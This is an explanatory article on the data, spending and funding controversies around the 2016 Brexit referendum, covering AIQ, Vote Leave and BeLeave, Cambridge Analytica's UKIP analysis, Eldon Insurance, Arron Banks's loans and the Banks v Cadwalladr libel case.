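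Vote Leave could have compiled such a list from its football competition, which offered £50 million to anyone who correctly predicted the results of the 2016 European championship. Entrants had to give their name, address, email address and telephone number, and say how they intended to vote. AIQ hosted the contest and processed the entries. The campaign could then contact undecided entrants again on Facebook or by phone. AIQ could also use Vote Leave's lists to find similar people who had never heard of the competition. In 2020 the ICO confirmed that AIQ had built lookalike audiences from data supplied by Vote Leave, though it did not say that this data included the competition entries.

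The committee put the odds of winning the competition at one in 9.2 quintillion, but they seem to have been even longer. The tournament had 36 group matches with three possible results each and 15 knockout matches with two possible winners each, so a random guesser's chance was one in 3³⁶ × 2¹⁵, or about one in 5,000 quintillion. Cummings wrote on his blog that the competition's purpose was to gather data from people "who usually ignore politics". The committee found no evidence of fraud but questioned whether this was ethical.

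Wylie thought AIQ's adverts were unusually effective. He said that 5% to 7% of people typically "converted", meaning that they clicked on an advert and then did something further, such as donating or signing up. He put the rate at 10% in one programme, compared with 1% or 2% for many online adverts. But he had seen AIQ's rates on American projects, and said he did not know the Brexit work intimately. Conversion rates also measure how well adverts recruit supporters, and show little about how many people changed their vote. Cummings's remark that Vote Leave "couldn't have done it without them", which AIQ displayed on its website for over a year, is a customer's praise rather than a measurement of the adverts' effect.

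### Whether Kogan's data reached the referendum

Most seriously, the committee suggested that AIQ might have used Kogan's Facebook data in the referendum. It reasoned that AIQ had already used the data in American elections, that the data included British users (at least a million, according to the ICO), and that some of these users were also in the audiences for AIQ's Leave adverts. Facebook's Mike Schroepfer had told the committee that this overlap was "effectively random chance".

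Some overlap was bound to occur. Suppose Facebook had 35 million British users. The one million in Kogan's data would be about 3% of them, so any list of 100,000 British users would include about 3,000 of those people by chance. Only a much larger overlap would suggest that AIQ had taken its list from him.

The finding that the overlap was no larger than chance depends on Facebook's own account. James Dipple-Johnstone, the deputy commissioner, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the ICO could not recreate how Facebook's platform worked. But Facebook had answered under a formal legal notice. The Labour MP Ian Lucas wanted the ICO to check independently because Facebook had an interest in the result.

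There are other reasons to doubt the theory. AIQ aimed 218 of Vote Leave's adverts at email addresses, but Kogan's list of the data his app had collected did not include email addresses. The scores he sold to SCL were for Americans. The committee was right that nobody had ruled out the transfer, but it had shown only that AIQ could have used the data.

### What the privacy regulators decided

The committee also concluded that AIQ had "handled, collected, stored and shared" UK citizens' data during its referendum work. AIQ did handle such data, because Vote Leave supplied it. The evidence that AIQ shared it is weaker. Vickery pointed to a spreadsheet of 1,438 people who were "apparently" British, judging by their email addresses. The ICO counted 1,439 exposed addresses, probably the same list, and found that only 397 related to the UK. Dipple-Johnstone said these had come from AIQ's other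 work for British organisations, not from Vote Leave, although the ICO did not know how AIQ had used them.

In March 2018 AIQ told the ICO that it was "not subject to" the regulator's jurisdiction and considered its involvement closed, but it began to cooperate fully in April. In July the ICO ordered AIQ to stop processing UK and EU citizens' data obtained from British political organisations or others for campaigning, analytics or advertising. AIQ appealed, seeking more detail, and accepted a clearer version of the order in October. The ICO found no further evidence of unlawful processing, and later received confirmation that AIQ had deleted the British data.

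The privacy commissioners of Canada and British Columbia were more critical. In November 2019 they found that AIQ had broken Canadian privacy law by failing to protect personal information properly and by using some of it without adequate consent. In particular, Vote Leave's supporters had not agreed to let AIQ give their details to Facebook to build custom and lookalike audiences. A year earlier, the ICO had said it had no evidence that Vote Leave processed data without consent. Byline Times attacked the ICO's closing letter under the heading "Contradicting Canada", and the two sets of findings on consent are hard to reconcile. The Canadian finding seems more persuasive, since someone who signs up for a campaign's emails would hardly expect it to give their address to Facebook.

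### Vote Leave, BeLeave and the spending limit

As the lead campaign, Vote Leave could spend up to £7 million. It could also donate to other campaigns, but the spending of any campaign it worked with under a common plan counted towards Vote Leave's limit. Shortly before the vote, Vote Leave donated more than £600,000 to BeLeave by paying AIQ directly.

Wylie said he was "absolutely convinced" that Vote Leave, BeLeave, Veterans for Britain and the DUP had a common plan. He asked how four supposedly independent groups had all found a company with almost no public presence. He also said that Vote Leave's lawyers had written BeLeave's constitution, and that Silvester had told him the project was "totally illegal". Silvester told the committee that there had been no coordination and that each group had given AIQ its own instructions. But he told Canadian MPs that AIQ had thought it "a little odd"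 that Vote Leave was paying BeLeave's bill (openparliament.ca, 2018). AIQ consulted the Electoral Commission's website and Vote Leave's own compliance staff, who were not a neutral source.

On the day Silvester appeared in London, the committee released a letter from Facebook. Channel 4 News' *AIQ chief quizzed by MPs over EU referendum* reported that the letter suggested Vote Leave and BeLeave had shared data files. Facebook had found three identical audiences on the two campaigns' pages. Silvester was surprised and promised to investigate. According to openparliament.ca, he later told Canadian MPs that a junior employee had copied a Vote Leave account when setting up BeLeave's, thinking they were the same campaign.

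The committee's interim report said that BeLeave had "used" these audiences. Vote Leave objected in BrexitCentral's *Vote Leave’s letter to Fake News Chair Damian Collins*. It had good reason, because Facebook's letter had also said that BeLeave created 16 adverts with the shared audiences but did not appear to have run any of them. In 2020 the ICO accepted that the overlap was an administrative error, which AIQ had corrected the next day, and found no other sharing of personal data between the four campaigns. An AIQ employee had confused the two campaigns, which is a little awkward for the company but proves very little.

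On 17 July 2018 the Electoral Commission ruled that Vote Leave and BeLeave had worked to a common plan. BeLeave's spending of more than £675,000 with AIQ therefore counted towards Vote Leave's limit, which Vote Leave exceeded by almost £450,000. The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 and Grimes £20,000, and referred Grimes and a Vote Leave official to the police. Vote Leave denied wrongdoing and appealed, but dropped the appeal in March 2019 and paid the fine.

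Grimes won his appeal in July 2019, and the court cancelled his fine. His case was mainly about whether he had registered BeLeave correctly, so it left the ruling against Vote Leave in place. In May 2020 the police announced that they would take no further action against either man. The ICO's finding about data is also consistent with the Commission's ruling, because two campaigns can plan their spending together without exchanging email addresses.

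### Changes to electoral law

The committee said in 2019 that electoral law was "not fit for purpose" because it was designed for leaflets and billboards. It wanted online political adverts to show who was behind them, clearer rules on the responsibilities of designated campaigns, and a separate category for digital spending. It also asked for a stronger Electoral Commission, whose maximum fine of £20,000 per offence is small compared with a £7 million campaign budget.

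Parliament has acted on some of this. Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an imprint stating who is responsible for it. An imprint would have shown Facebook users who was promoting an advert, but not why they had been chosen to see it. The Act also tightened the rules on joint spending by parties and other campaigners at elections. Referendum campaigners already had to count spending under a common plan, so the dispute over BeLeave was more about evidence than about a missing rule.

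The Act went against the committee's wishes on the Commission's powers. It stopped the Commission from bringing prosecutions and allowed ministers to issue a statement of priorities that the Commission must take into account. It did not raise the maximum fine, which the government proposed increasing to £500,000 in July 2025.

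## Leave.EU and whether Cambridge Analytica worked on the referendum

Nobody disputed that AIQ had worked for Vote Leave, but it was in doubt whether Cambridge Analytica had worked for Leave.EU, because the people who had announced that it was working for the campaign later denied it. Both organisations stood to gain from the association in late 2015, when Leave.EU wanted designation as the official Leave campaign and Cambridge Analytica wanted clients. By 2018 regulators were investigating, and both had reasons to play the relationship down.

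### Claims and denials

At his first hearing, in February 2018, Nix told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that his company had done nothing for any referendum campaign. The members confronted him with a series of earlier statements:

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2015 | Banks's book, *The Bad Boys of Brexit* | "We have hired Cambridge Analytica" |
| 18 November 2015 | Brittany Kaiser, on the panel at Leave.EU's launch | The company would run large-scale research for the campaign |
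| November 2015 | Tweet by Wigmore | Leave.EU "brings in" Cambridge Analytica |
| February 2016 | Article in *Campaign* magazine under Nix's name | The company had "already helped supercharge" Leave.EU's social media campaign |
| February 2017 | Nix, quoted in *Bloomberg Businessweek* | "We did undertake some work with Leave.eu" |
| April 2017 | Tweet by Wigmore, recommending the company to the Conservatives | "we did apparently" use it |

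Nix blamed the *Campaign* article on a "slightly overzealous PR consultant", who had written it in anticipation of work that never started. He said the company had corrected the error immediately, but Collins pointed out that the article was still on the magazine's website. Nix said that by "work" in the *Bloomberg* quotation he had meant meetings about a possible contract. He called Banks's statement untrue and said that suing over it would have been a poor use of time.

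He also offered to show the committee bank statements to prove that Leave.EU had never paid his company. These would have settled very little, because the dispute turned out to be about work that nobody had paid for and that had been billed to a different organisation.

### The work on UKIP's data

Kaiser contradicted Nix seven weeks later. She told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that from September 2015 she had pitched to Leave.EU, to Banks's insurance business and to the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which had long campaigned to leave the EU. She believed that Steve Bannon, who sat on Cambridge Analytica's board and later became Trump's chief strategist, had made the introduction. Banks later confirmed this.

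Leave.EU had hardly any data of its own at that stage, so Cambridge Analytica started with UKIP's. In late October someone from the party brought an old desktop computer to the company's Mayfair office, containing UKIP's membership records and the results of a survey of its members. Cambridge Analytica's data scientists matched the two and sorted the members into groups. Around the time of the launch, Kaiser then spent three days at Leave.EU's London office explaining the findings to the staff who wrote its campaign messages.

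By her account, the company did the analysis and Leave.EU heard the results. But she never handed over the written report, because nobody had signed a contract and her superiors told her not to. The company invoiced UKIP for £41,500 and was never paid. UKIP kept the £42,000 that Banks had given it to cover the bill.

Kaiser supplied a proposal called *Leave.EU: Psychographic Targeting for Britain*, which the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published along with a legal opinion and some of her emails. The next phase would have cost £496,500, or £808,100 with extra data and software. Cambridge Analytica planned to build its model from two surveys of 40,000 people each. Kaiser said such models would be less accurate in Britain than in America because the company could get less data about each person. She said none of this later work went ahead.

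The legal opinion is dated 17 November 2015, the day before the launch. Cambridge Analytica had paid a senior barrister, Philip Coppel QC, to advise on what it could do with UKIP's data. Coppel and Matthew Richardson, UKIP's secretary, both signed the opinion. Richardson had attended most of the pitches. Lucas, a lawyer, said Richardson had in effect commissioned an opinion from himself, and Kaiser agreed that this was probably not normal practice.

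The committee published more of Kaiser's emails in July 2019. According to TechCrunch, Cambridge Analytica's chief operating officer asked before the launch whether the speakers could say that they had analysed UKIP's data. Richardson replied, "I would rather we didn't, to be honest". Kaiser had told MPs that there were five personality types, but one email lists four groups, "Eager activist", "Young reformer", "Disaffected Tories" and "Left behinds", and these labels describe political outlook more than personality.

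The emails also show that the company's own staff saw a legal problem with microtargeting. Richardson planned for Cambridge Analytica to return a summary of the groups to UKIP, which could pass it to Leave.EU because it named nobody. David Wilkinson, the chief data scientist, pointed out that microtargeting would also require the company to take Leave.EU's list of supporters and work out which group each person probably belonged to, so that the campaign could send them suitable messages. This would produce personal data about named people, which the legal opinion did not cover. A colleague wrote that it was "helpful to know that we haven't already broken the law", but that the advice gave no clear guidance on the larger plan.

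In January 2020 Kaiser began releasing more documents on Twitter. The first batches concerned elections in Malaysia, Kenya and Brazil, and added little about Leave.EU.

Nix's denial was too broad. He could fairly say that UKIP was the client on paper, but he had ruled out paid or unpaid work for any campaign, and his staff had analysed UKIP's data to help Leave.EU. He had also told the committee that the company could not give a client a meaningful demonstration without the client's data and a lot of modelling. His staff had done that kind of modelling with UKIP's data. In her 2019 letter to Collins, Kaiser also claimed that Leave.EU later used the analysis during the referendum. The evidence for this is much weaker, because she had no direct knowledge of it and relied partly on Banks and Wigmore's later boasts.

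### What Banks and Wigmore said about the company

Banks and Wigmore appeared voluntarily before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 12 June 2018. Banks said that Cambridge Analytica had made a pitch and that Leave.EU would have used the company if Leave.EU had been designated the official Leave campaign. The campaign had said so in its application to the Electoral Commission. He conceded that "hired" was a poor choice of word in his book, since Leave.EU had neither signed a contract nor paid anything. He had come to think of the company as an advertising agency with a good story. He said he was put off by an offer to raise £5 million if he paid £1 million upfront, which struck him as "a bit of a fraud".

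Banks and Wigmore confirmed more of Kaiser's account of the UKIP work than they disputed. Banks agreed that UKIP had sent Cambridge Analytica its data, that the company had done some "scoping work" and that an invoice had followed. Wigmore said that "of course" the company had done some work to prepare the pitch. Banks was less convincing about the money. He first said he had answered "Not on your life" when Cambridge Analytica asked him to pay the bill, but later agreed that he had given UKIP £42,000 to pay it. When Collins asked why he had not left UKIP to sort it out or paid the company directly, Banks replied, "I don't know. That is just the way it was."

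They described their own data work as fairly ordinary. Leave.EU had more than a million followers on social media, and its staff made topical images and videos quickly, including one aimed at Green voters about African farmers' access to the British market. It paid Goddard Gunster, an American firm that specialised in referendums, £20,000 a month for strategy. The campaign decided where Nigel Farage, UKIP's leader, should speak by looking at where its supporters lived and using Google Analytics, a standard tool for studying website visitors.

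Wigmore had previously claimed that 20 mathematicians and actuaries in Bristol had built an artificial intelligence system for the campaign, with early help from Cambridge Analytica. He now said that this was wrong and that the actuaries had worked only on insurance. He also withdrew what he had told Emma Briant, an academic who had recorded their interviews, about a data operation at the University of Mississippi. Kaiser had alleged that Banks's company Big Data Dolphins sent British people's data there. Banks said that the Mississippi office was empty and that he had met no one from the state until after the referendum.

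Wigmore said he was an "agent provocateur" whose job was to exaggerate. If so, neither his boasts nor his retractions are good evidence of whether Cambridge Analytica worked on the campaign. The emails and the invoice are more useful because people wrote them at the time, for each other.

The regulators reached much the same view. In May 2018 the Electoral Commission found that the relationship had not developed beyond initial scoping work, and that Leave.EU had received no donations or paid-for services from Cambridge Analytica for its referendum campaign. In October 2020, after her staff had searched Cambridge Analytica's computers, Denham concluded in a letter that SCL and Cambridge Analytica were not involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries about UKIP's data, which Leave.EU did not appear to have taken forward. The word "enquiries" understates an analysis that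 the company priced at £41,500, but nobody has produced evidence that Cambridge Analytica targeted British voters in 2016.

### Eldon's customers

A separate allegation concerned Banks's company Eldon Insurance, which sold car insurance under the brand GoSkippy. Kaiser said in a written statement, reported by The Herald, that misuse of data was "rife" among Banks's businesses and campaigns. She said that in about November 2015 she had visited the Bristol building Eldon shared with Leave.EU and watched at least 20 people phoning the public with a survey about the EU. The callers told her they were using the insurance database, but she had only their word for this. InFacts, a pro-EU website, quoted a more cautious passage, in which she said it "seemed" to her that both organisations were using the same staff and data.

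Banks told Reuters that her testimony was "sheer whoppers" (Insurance Journal, 2018). Eldon also issued a denial, according to Insurance Age's *Eldon Insurance states none of its data was used by Leave.eu campaign*. Banks told MPs that Kaiser could not have visited an insurance call centre in Bristol because Eldon's was in Durban, South Africa. But he also said that Leave.EU had its own call centre in the Bristol office, so she could have seen people making calls there. His answer did not establish whose phone numbers the callers had.

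The ICO's findings were about emails. It found that Leave.EU's newsletter went to almost 300,000 Eldon customers who had not agreed to receive it, and that Leave.EU sent its own supporters 1,069,852 emails with a GoSkippy banner and a discount offer. The GoSkippy emails went out after the referendum, so they were adverts for insurance rather than attempts to win votes. Dipple-Johnstone told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that a member of staff at one organisation could select one of the other's mailing lists.

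In February 2019 the ICO fined Leave.EU £15,000 for using insurance customers' details, as Research Live's *Leave campaign and Eldon Insurance fined as ICO opens audit* reported. It also fined Leave.EU £45,000 and Eldon £60,000 over the GoSkippy adverts. The companies appealed against the two larger fines, but the First-tier Tribunal dismissed their appeals in 2020 and the Upper Tribunal did the same in 2021. None of these fines depended on Kaiser's account of the phone calls, and they are not evidence for or against it.

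The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee concluded in its final report that Eldon and Leave.EU had a "porous relationship", with no attempt to keep them strictly apart. It also found that Banks and Wigmore had given misleading evidence about this, and said they had "less than a passing regard for the truth". Banks had told the members categorically that Leave.EU used no Eldon data. The newsletter shows that this was false, but not that he knew about the newsletter when he said it.

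### The Russian embassy, the walkout and the complaint of bias

Two days before the hearing, *The Sunday Times* had reported on Banks's contacts with Russian officials. Banks said these consisted of two lunches with the Russian ambassador and one meeting with a businessman the ambassador had introduced him to. The businessman wanted to combine six Russian gold mines. Banks consulted two people who knew the industry, both of whom urged caution, and said he had taken the idea no further. At the second lunch, after Trump's election, he and Wigmore gave the ambassador a phone number for Trump's transition team. Both men denied that the Russian government had given them money for the referendum.

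Banks also disputed the newspaper's claim that he had visited Moscow in February 2016, and offered the committee his passports, which he said contained Russian visas only from 2014 and 2015. Wigmore admitted that he used to tell journalists, as a joke, that Banks was in Moscow. Collins said that they would not be there if Banks's press man had always told the truth.

The two men left for a lunch appointment after 300 numbered questions. They said Collins had promised that the session would last only another 20 minutes, and they refused his request for five more minutes so that Lucas could finish. The committee later said they had walked out to avoid questions about the embassy. That may be right, but the transcript does not prove it, because they had already answered many questions about the embassy and Lucas had not yet said what he wanted to ask.

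Throughout the hearing the witnesses complained that the committee was biased. Banks thought that all its members had voted Remain, and objected that they had called nobody from the Remain campaign. Collins replied that the committee would have put the same questions to Remain campaigners if anyone had made similar allegations about them. Banks also objected that the committee had published one of Briant's recordings the day before a court hearing in Mississippi, where a group that he said wanted a second referendum used it against his companies. Collins said that Parliament's recess had determined the date. He also told the witnesses that Briant had not been compelled to hand over the evidence, then corrected himself and said that the committee had ordered her to.

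The feud continued outside Parliament. The Bristol Cable (2018) reported that Banks wrote to every household in Collins's constituency, calling him a "snake in the grass", after Collins asked for an American-style investigation into Russian meddling. The complaint of bias had some merit, because the MPs concentrated on one side of the referendum. But Banks and Wigmore had drawn much of that attention themselves by making claims they later withdrew.

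The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's interim report found that Arron Banks and Andy Wigmore of Leave.EU had misled it about the number of their meetings at the Russian embassy. Its final report called for independent investigations into foreign influence in recent British votes, including the referendum. The government replied that it had seen no evidence of successful interference, and in July 2020 it rejected a similar request from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the UK had not violated the right to free elections. In December 2025 ministers commissioned a review of current safeguards against foreign money in politics, but not an inquiry into the 2016 vote.

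### The source of Banks's money

Lucas described Banks at the hearing as the biggest political donor in British history. Christian Matheson, a Labour member, put Banks's support for Leave at £9.6 million, which Banks would not confirm from memory. Much of it was lent to Better for the Country, the company that ran Leave.EU. Banks said that he was the lender and that Rock Services, another of his companies, had only delivered the cash. After Rebecca Pow questioned him at length about his insurance group, he refused for a time to discuss his finances further. The committee concluded in July 2018 that he had failed to show that the money came from within the UK.

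The Electoral Commission had already fined Leave.EU £70,000 in May. It found that the campaign had failed to report at least £77,380 of spending, which took it more than 10% over its £700,000 limit, and had reported its loans inaccurately. A court later reduced the total to £66,000. The Commission also referred Leave.EU's chief executive, Liz Bilney, to the police, who ended their investigation in September 2019 for lack of evidence.

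In November 2018 the Commission made a more serious referral, to the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. It said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that Banks was not the true source of £8 million in loans, and that the money had come through Rock Holdings, an Isle of Man company legally barred from funding a referendum campaign.

The National Crime Agency reported in September 2019 that it had found no evidence of the suspected offences. Banks had borrowed the money from Rock Holdings, a company he controlled, and was legally entitled to borrow it and lend it on. The agency had received no evidence that a third party had financed the loans or that Banks had acted on anyone's behalf. The Electoral Commission accepted this conclusion in a joint statement with Banks on 29 April 2020. The committee was right that the route of the money was obscure when it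 questioned Banks, but the agency's finding answers the suspicion that someone else had supplied it.

### Banks v Cadwalladr

That joint statement became important in a libel case. Banks had sued Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who did most to expose the Cambridge Analytica affair, over a TED talk in April 2019 and a tweet that linked to it. In the talk she said he had lied about his "covert relationship" with the Russian government. A judge ruled before the trial that her words meant that Banks had lied about a secret relationship with Russia in connection with accepting illegal foreign funding. Cadwalladr said she had not intended this meaning and did not try to prove it true.

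The High Court therefore had to decide whether she had reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, and whether it had seriously harmed Banks's reputation. In June 2022 Mrs Justice Steyn dismissed his claim. She held that the public interest defence protected the talk only until 29 April 2020, when the Commission accepted the agency's findings. The talk stayed online after that, but the judge was not persuaded that it then caused Banks serious harm.

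In February 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed with her on this point. It held that the talk had caused serious harm after 29 April 2020, when Cadwalladr no longer had a defence. Banks received £35,000 in damages but lost his appeal over the tweet, and the ruling that the talk had been lawful in its first year still stood. Neither court decided whether Banks had lied about his dealings with Russia or accepted foreign money. English libel law presumes that a defamatory statement is false unless the defendant proves otherwise, and Cadwalladr had not tried to prove that her statement was true.
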